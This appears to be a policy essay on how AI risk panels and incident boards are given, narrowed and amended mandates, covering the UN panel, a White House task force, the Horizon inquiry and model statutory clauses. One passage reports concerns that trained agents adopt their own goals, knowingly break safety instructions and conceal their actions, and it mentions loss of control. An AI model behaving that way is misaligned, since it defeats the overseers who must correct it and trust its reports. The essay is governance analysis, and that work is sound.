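Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) argued for a broad panel in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, published while governments were still negotiating. They proposed four working groups, on capabilities and risks, effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and sustainable development. They argued that these subjects interest many kinds of country and need different expertise, so the panel could draw on more regions and disciplines. A government with no large AI developer may care more about whether AI can help its farmers than about losing control of an agent, and may see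 little reason to support a panel that studies only loss of control. The Assembly adopted a broad mandate without a vote, which fits this argument but doesn't prove that breadth was the reason.

A broad mandate can leave too little time for rare, extreme risks. If the UN panel's 40 members divided evenly among the seven domains of its report, each domain would have fewer than six people. The panel's standard of evidence could also lead it to neglect these risks. Co-chair Maria Ressa said that the panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Scientists are least likely to agree about disasters that have never happened. However, the preliminary report describes the mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreements, so the panel could still include an extreme risk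 and note that scientists disagree about it.

The panel's broad scope has not kept it from addressing extreme risks so far. Ressa's three-point summary of the report included "control is not guaranteed", and the first thematic brief was about loss of control. But that brief followed a well-publicized incident, and a danger that has not yet produced one would be a harder test.

A narrow mandate protects time for extreme risks but can make the body look partisan. When the panel presented its brief in New York, Ressa complained that people treat AI risk as either existential or unimportant. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* also quotes panel member Joelle Barral, who said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Opponents could dismiss a panel that studied only extinction as taking one side in that dispute. But Barral is an executive at Google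 DeepMind, so critics could also suspect her of defending her industry. The resolution allows such members if they disclose their interests, while Morse and colleagues would have kept people with current ties to industry or government off the main expert committee.

Narrow mandates also tend to miss harms that accumulate. The preliminary report warned of a "gradual erosion of information integrity", as quoted in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, but no single day of that erosion would count as a catastrophe. The American Act defines global catastrophic risk in terms of "events or incidents", and even its climate example covers only "sudden and severe" changes.

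The best solution is probably a broad scope with some compulsory contents. The American Act requires the report to list threats, including very unlikely ones, and to give separate estimates for the worst where feasible, so the writers can't drop an extreme risk because other subjects filled the report. The UN resolution could have done something similar by making a working group on extreme risks permanent, but it only lets the panel set up groups "as needed". A compulsory chapter can still be badly done, and numerical estimates of unprecedented events may look more precise than they are. The Act partly deals with the false precision by requiring the writers to describe the uncertainties.

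Another useful proposal from Morse and colleagues was that reports present all credible positions. Their plan for final approval was riskier. A council of 40 governments would have approved the annual report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus, and could have changed the text by the same majority. With all 40 voting, that majority is 27 votes, so 14 governments could have blocked a report whose warnings they disliked. The Assembly's resolution does not provide for such a vote.

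### Handing a case to investigators

An assessment can raise a question that only an investigation can answer. In its brief, the UN panel raised the concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. Checking whether this happened at OpenAI would require the company's training records, which were outside the scope of METR and Redwood's work. The panel could publish its concern but had no formal way to pass the question to anyone who could get the records.

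None of the four mandates provides for a referral to an investigating body. The closest provisions lead somewhere else:

- The American Act links its work to emergency planning. The government must write a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe, test it in an exercise, and report the results to Congress.
- Warner's bill would require the director of NIST to notify the Attorney General if a company released a frontier model without first giving the NSA access. That is a referral for a missed legal duty, and it would not apply to a company that complied but had a dangerous model. In that case the NSA would only share guidance for the company to follow voluntarily.
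- The same bill would set up a public database of AI incidents, for which NIST would have to identify causal factors. Reporting would be voluntary, and the bill does not require NIST to pass serious cases to the Risk Board or to investigators.

The EU's qualified alert is nearer to a referral, because it goes to an office that can demand information from the company.

A drafter could connect an assessor to an incident board with a clause like this:

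*If a third of the assessing body's members have reason to believe that a particular AI system has shown behavior or a capability that could contribute to a catastrophe, they may refer it to the investigating board. The referral must give the facts, the reasons, and the evidence most likely to disappear. The board must order the developer to preserve that evidence. Within 14 days it must decide whether to open an inquiry and publish its reasons, except for details that would help someone cause harm.*

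The clause requires a referral to concern a particular system, so the assessors could not refer AI in general. It would also cover the biological weapon case, because a capability is enough for a referral even if nobody has been hurt.

One objection to referrals is that companies may tell assessors less if a conversation could lead to an inquiry. The mandate could reduce this problem by barring regulators from punishing a company solely on the basis of information it volunteered, as the 2023 proposal for the Cyber Safety Review Board did. Another objection is that referrals would draw scientists into politics. This would be a serious problem for the UN panel, because referring an American company would immediately cause a diplomatic dispute, and no international board exists to receive the referral. At the General Assembly in September, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain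 under human control. According to dpa-AFX, Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call for governments to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Verification might require some access to companies' systems, but convening governments would not by itself give anyone the power to examine a company's records. For now, a referral clause is more practical within one country.

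Investigators should also share information with the assessors. If investigators found that a particular kind of training had encouraged agents to deceive their developer, the assessors would need to revise their estimates for every model trained that way. The mandate could require the board, after each case, to send the assessors its findings, including any confidential evidence they have clearance to see.

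## Narrowing or amending a mandate in force

Adding a referral clause to an existing body or correcting a trigger that missed an incident requires amending the body's mandate. But a body can also change direction without an amendment. The table lists seven ways to change what a body does, from lightest to heaviest.

| Method | Who usually decides | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Published list of issues | The chair or panel | The list must stay within the terms of reference |
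| Selection criteria | The board | Outsiders can compare each case with the criteria |
| Division of work among subgroups | The chair | The full body approves the results |
| Reissued terms of reference | The minister who set up the inquiry | Consultation with the chair and a statement to Parliament |
| Charter renewal | The agency or the President | An expiry date and public notice |
| Regulation | A minister or agency | Public comment, or a legislature's right to object |
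| New statute | The legislature | Public debate and a vote |

A list of issues turns general terms of reference into questions for witnesses. The Horizon inquiry published a provisional list, took comments and held a public hearing on it in November 2021 before finalizing it. A list can't add subjects to the terms, but it can leave out a subject they cover without anyone noticing. A mandate can prevent this by requiring the chair to show which part of the terms each question addresses, so that any part without a question is easy to see.

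Selection criteria help when the terms cover far more cases than the body can examine. Britain's Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse had to consider institutions of every kind across England and Wales. It published criteria for choosing among them and completed 15 investigations in about seven years, without asking a minister for narrower terms.

Dividing the work among subgroups is just as quick, but it leaves the poorest record of what the body has dropped.

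### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, with a mandate broad enough to cover almost any AI policy. According to the announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, the task force was to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and protect the interests of all Americans. It would also handle the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

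The charter was nearly as broad. The Wall Street Journal and Politico reported on a copy before the task force adopted it, as UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* notes, so the adopted text may differ. Its subjects ranged from biosecurity and the water supply to banking, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists what the task force must cover in a report to Trump within 120 days:

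- AI risks
- cybersecurity
- civil liberties
- standards for advanced models
- the possible consequences of excessive regulation

The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. But it tells the task force to plan for AI threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", as quoted in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*. Officials could cite those words to exclude almost any proposal for new rules.

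The task force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120 days, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The period therefore ends around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting the task force commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of experts from outside the government. The report will cover three areas:

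- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning technology that can do both good and harm
- model control and accountability

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that specific officials took on other parts of the work. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. He and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems.

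These assignments narrowed a very broad charter to a few manageable jobs within eleven days of the announcement. No one had to amend the text, and the task force can take up other subjects at any time. But none of the assignments covers civil liberties, which the final report is supposed to address. Someone else may be working on it, or the report may cover it in a paragraph. A charter can reduce the risk of a subject being overlooked by requiring the chair to publish a list of all the subjects it covers, naming the person responsible for each and marking those not yet assigned.

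The task force can't delegate powers it lacks. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so Michael's reporting system will depend on cooperation unless Congress acts. The task force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate delayed notification, but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg.

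The results so far are mostly promises with deadlines. On 3 December the task force met six of the companies that had signed the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for keeping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

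Both dates fall before the 120 days end, so the task force could report which companies had kept their promises. That would be a real but limited test, because checking current controls doesn't explain why earlier ones failed. The science council does not appear to have published its risk report by early December.

Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that after 120 days, the government could extend the task force's work or transfer its functions to an agency. A transfer can narrow a mandate even if its wording stays the same, because the new agency may lack the money or staff to carry it out. The Commerce Department's center for testing AI models seems suited to the technical work, but it has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center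 for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A transfer clause should therefore require the money and staff to move with the duties.

### Reissuing the terms of an inquiry

The Inquiries Act 2005 lets a British minister change a statutory inquiry's terms of reference at any time if the minister considers that the public interest requires it. The minister must first consult the chair, but does not need the chair's agreement, and must afterwards give Parliament a statement of the new terms. A chair who objects can protest in public or resign, and someone affected can ask a court whether the minister acted lawfully, but otherwise the decision stands.

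The Act applies the same procedure to adding a subject and removing one. That is a weakness, because a minister whose own department is under review has much more to gain from removing a subject than from adding one.

The Horizon inquiry shows how much amending a mandate can help. Hundreds of people who ran post office branches had been convicted of theft or false accounting based on faulty figures from the Horizon software. In September 2020 the government set up a non-statutory inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge. Its original terms of reference excluded the prosecutions, the main concern of most victims, and the main campaign group refused to take part.

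In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions. The next month the minister responsible, Paul Scully, told Parliament that he would convert the inquiry into a statutory one from 1 June. The Act lets a minister do this to an inquiry already under way and change its terms at the same time.

| | First terms, September 2020 | Revised terms, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel evidence | No | Yes |
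| Prosecutions | "Post Office Ltd's prosecution function" was outside the scope | The inquiry would examine the use of Horizon data in "taking action against persons alleged to be responsible for shortfalls" |
| The 2019 settlement with claimants | Outside the scope | Still outside, but the inquiry could examine the events that led to it |
| Expected report | Summer 2021 | Autumn 2022 |

Removing the exclusion mattered at least as much as adding the powers. A panel can use its powers only within its terms of reference, so even with the right to demand documents, Williams could not have asked for the prosecution files if the exclusion had remained.

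The conversion also gave Williams powers he turned out to need. In 2023 the Post Office's late disclosure of documents delayed the hearings, and he used these powers to issue formal demands backed by the threat of criminal penalties.

The amendment helped delay the final report. The first volume came out in July 2025, nearly three years after the revised date, though late documents and the size of the scandal also contributed. The amendment came at a fairly good time, eight months before the main hearings began, so few witnesses had to return to answer questions they had not expected.

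For an AI incident, the equivalent would be a review of one breach that uncovered evidence about the model's training. If the terms of reference excluded training, the minister would have to amend them, ideally before the developer's engineers testified.

### Renewing a charter every two years

American advisory committees come up for amendment on a schedule. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that include outsiders and advise the executive branch. A committee can't meet without a filed charter that states its objectives, scope and duties. The committee expires after two years unless the government renews it or a statute sets a different term.

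The charter of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which advises the Defense Department, is typical. It describes the board's duration as "continuing", but the board ends when it completes its mission or two years after the charter is filed, whichever comes first, unless the department renews it.

An agency that renews a charter can rewrite the scope at the same time. It must consult the General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees across the government, and publish a notice, but neither step gives the committee a veto. Expiry usefully forces someone to ask every two years whether the committee is still useful, a sensible interval for a subject that changes as fast as AI. But it also lets an official end a committee by not renewing its charter, without having to explain why.

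The Act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials. The White House task force lists two outsiders, the investor David Sacks and the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, as "external participants". That label could matter because a federal appeals court held in 2005 that outsiders don't bring a group of officials under the Act unless they have a vote or a veto. If Sacks and Rice have neither, the task force can probably avoid the Act's rules on charters, open meetings and expiry.

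The government should still decide at regular intervals whether a review board continues, but the board's mandate should change what happens if no decision is made. The mandate could provide that the board continues unless the government ends it in writing with reasons, and that any open review continues until its report is finished. This would have helped the Cyber Safety Review Board, which lost its members in the middle of a case.

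### Regulation, statute and treaty

A legislature can set a law's purpose and leave the details to regulation, which is faster to change. For example, the European Commission can change the computing threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

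But the Commission has no such power over the Act's definition of a serious incident, though it can publish guidance on what the definition means. Changing the definition would take new legislation, so the law is harder to update for new kinds of accident than for larger models.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review three of the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to send the legislature its recommended changes. The three terms are *frontier model*, *frontier developer* and *large frontier developer*, which means a frontier developer with annual revenue of more than $500 million.

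All three determine who must obey the law. The definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk" are not on the list, so the department has no duty to ask whether more kinds of event should be reported to the state. Even if it recommended covering twice as many companies, the Hugging Face breach would still fall below the threshold. This part of the law updates only who is covered, although the Governor's office defended the law as designed to be updated as threats changed.

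The gap has a reasonable explanation. A computing threshold goes out of date predictably as hardware improves, and engineers can recommend a new figure. What counts as a serious incident is partly a political question, which legislators may prefer to decide themselves. But the department only makes recommendations, so asking it about incidents would still have left the decision with the legislature.

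From 2027, SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual, anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If that summary is nearly empty after a year in which breaches occurred, it will be good evidence that the law's definition of an incident is too narrow. The legislature would still have to pass any amendment, including one that adds the wider monitoring duty OpenAI requested.

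Regulation isn't always quick either. The Chemical Safety Board's reporting rule came into force 30 years after Congress created the board, and only after a court ordered the board to write it. A statute that leaves details to a regulator should therefore set a deadline and provide a temporary definition.

New federal statutes may become easier to pass in January. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict.

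Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of those voting, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it could need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

International agreements take even longer to amend. The World Health Organization's COVID-19 committee asked for an intermediate level of alert in January 2020. In 2022, governments set up a group to negotiate changes to the International Health Regulations, and they adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, five years and eight months after the committee's request, and the United States had rejected them by then.

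The "pandemic emergency", the higher level that governments added instead, is for a communicable disease that meets all of these conditions:

- It is spreading widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society.

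Nearly 200 governments had to agree, and they presumably found it easier to accept a label for the worst disasters than one that might bring travel restrictions on weaker evidence. An international AI body could hardly wait as long as they took, so it should be able to change its alert levels without renegotiating its founding agreement.

### Scope drift

A mandate usually grows one task at a time, as the body accepts extra work because a subject is in the news and nobody else has taken it on. Suppose a board with ten investigators adds one minor subject a year, and each takes up half of one person's time. After five years, a quarter of the staff's time goes to work that the mandate's drafters never planned.

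New bodies can cause the same trouble by taking on overlapping work. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will organize the department's civil and criminal enforcement on AI and be the department's main contact for the White House group. In the House, a new caucus of more than two dozen members plans to assess the causes of AI incidents through its contacts in industry and government.

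All three groups could question the same company about the same breach, or each could assume that another was doing so. The link with prosecutors could also discourage companies from using Michael's reporting system, so the system needs a written rule on who may see reports and how they may use them.

To limit scope drift, each addition to a mandate should be visible and temporary. The body should say what it will postpone to make room for the new subject, and the addition should expire unless someone makes a case for keeping it. This is better than rigid terms because some additions are necessary, as in the Horizon inquiry, which would have failed without one.

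### Narrowing by the party under review

A company that can't stop a review may still be able to narrow its scope. The most direct way is through a contract, as when OpenAI defined the period that METR and Redwood would examine. A company can also lobby the official who can amend the terms, or help write the advice that official relies on.

The White House task force is exposed to the last of these. According to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026), almost all of the first 13 people Trump named to the science council writing its risk report were current or former chief executives of major technology companies. University scientists were nearly absent. Officials also reportedly expect to manage AI risks mainly through industry. The council might still write a tough report, since executives know where their systems are weak and a company may want its rivals held to a higher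 standard. But its members have an obvious interest in how much "model control and accountability" covers.

Governments can also informally change who directs their own expert bodies. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others think the closer connection could bring the center more money and influence. Either way, different people may now direct the center's work, without a public amendment to its mandate.

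The mandate should let companies argue publicly for a narrower scope, since a developer may be right that a proposed definition would cover thousands of harmless events. It should give the decision to people with no stake in the outcome.

### Changes in the middle of a review

Late changes are unfair to witnesses who prepared for one set of questions and then face another. They also make it easy to suppress a finding. If investigators have just asked for training records, an amendment that limits the review to "the events of the breach" can let the company avoid answering the request.

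A complete ban on late changes would be worse, because investigators learn what to ask as they go. It makes more sense to treat widening a mandate differently from narrowing it. Widening delays the findings, but an early report on the original questions can partly make up for that. Narrowing can destroy the value of work already done, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for it that couldn't wait until the next case. If money runs out, the board can publish what it has found and say which questions it didn't answer.

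### A model amendment clause

The clause below is for a permanent board created by statute, for which a Secretary is responsible. It would be much weaker in an executive order, which the next President could revoke. A company could use most of it in a contract with an outside investigator, with the company taking the Secretary's role.

**1.** *The Secretary may amend the board's subject matter, trigger and definitions by regulation. Only the legislature may change its purpose or powers.*

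This line separates the parts of the mandate that date quickly from those that should last. The Secretary can add a new kind of incident within months, which is impossible under SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. But a Secretary who dislikes the board can't remove its subpoena power or give it the job of promoting the industry.

**2.** *At least 30 days before making an amendment, the Secretary must publish the text, the reasons, and any request or advice about it from a company that the board could review.*

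British law requires a minister to tell Parliament about new terms, but not until after changing them. Thirty days' notice gives victims and researchers a chance to object before a change takes effect. Publishing the companies' requests lets them make their case and lets readers see who proposed a narrower definition. The Secretary could withhold details that would help someone carry out an attack.

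**3.** *An amendment that narrows the mandate also needs the consent of a majority of the board's members. A member with a financial interest in a company that the amendment would benefit may not vote.*

The Inquiries Act requires a minister only to consult, while this line requires the board's agreement to any change that would remove something from its mandate. If a board refuses to give up a subject that it should, the Secretary can ask the legislature to remove it. People will also disagree about whether a change narrows the mandate, for example if it swaps one item on a list for another. The board should treat a change as narrowing if it would exclude any event that the mandate previously covered.

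**4.** *A narrowing amendment does not apply to a review already open, or to any event that happened before the Secretary published the proposal.*

The first half protects investigators who are close to finding something embarrassing. The second half deals with incidents that only the company knows about. An unscrupulous company could use a delay like the one before OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to lobby for an exemption that covers its own incident.

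**5.** *The board may widen an open review by majority vote if it needs further evidence to answer its questions. It must state what other work it will postpone, let earlier witnesses respond to the new questions, and still report on the original ones by the original date.*

This line lets the board follow evidence from a breach back into training without a minister's permission. Each condition adds work when the board widens its scope, so the board has a reason to do so only when the evidence justifies that work. The early report matters most to the victims, who might otherwise wait years for an answer that investigators already had.

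**6.** *A subject added to the mandate by regulation lapses after two years unless the Secretary or two-thirds of the board renews it with published reasons. Reviews already open continue.*

The two-year limit comes from the advisory committee law, but here it applies to the added subjects rather than to the board itself. If a subject has produced no cases in that time, it will probably lapse without opposition. The board's own power to renew prevents a Secretary from dropping an awkward subject by staying silent.

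**7.** *Every January the board must test its trigger and definitions against the previous year's incidents, including incidents that fell outside them, and publish its recommendations. The Secretary must accept or reject each one within 60 days, with reasons. If the Secretary does not reply, a recommendation to add an event to the trigger takes effect for one year.*

SB 53's annual review would have been far more useful if its text had included the words "including incidents that fell outside them". A board that looked only at the cases it had accepted would conclude every year that its trigger worked. The clause's last sentence is its most aggressive, so it covers only what the board itself may review. A new reporting duty for companies, with fines for breaking it, should still go through the full rulemaking process.
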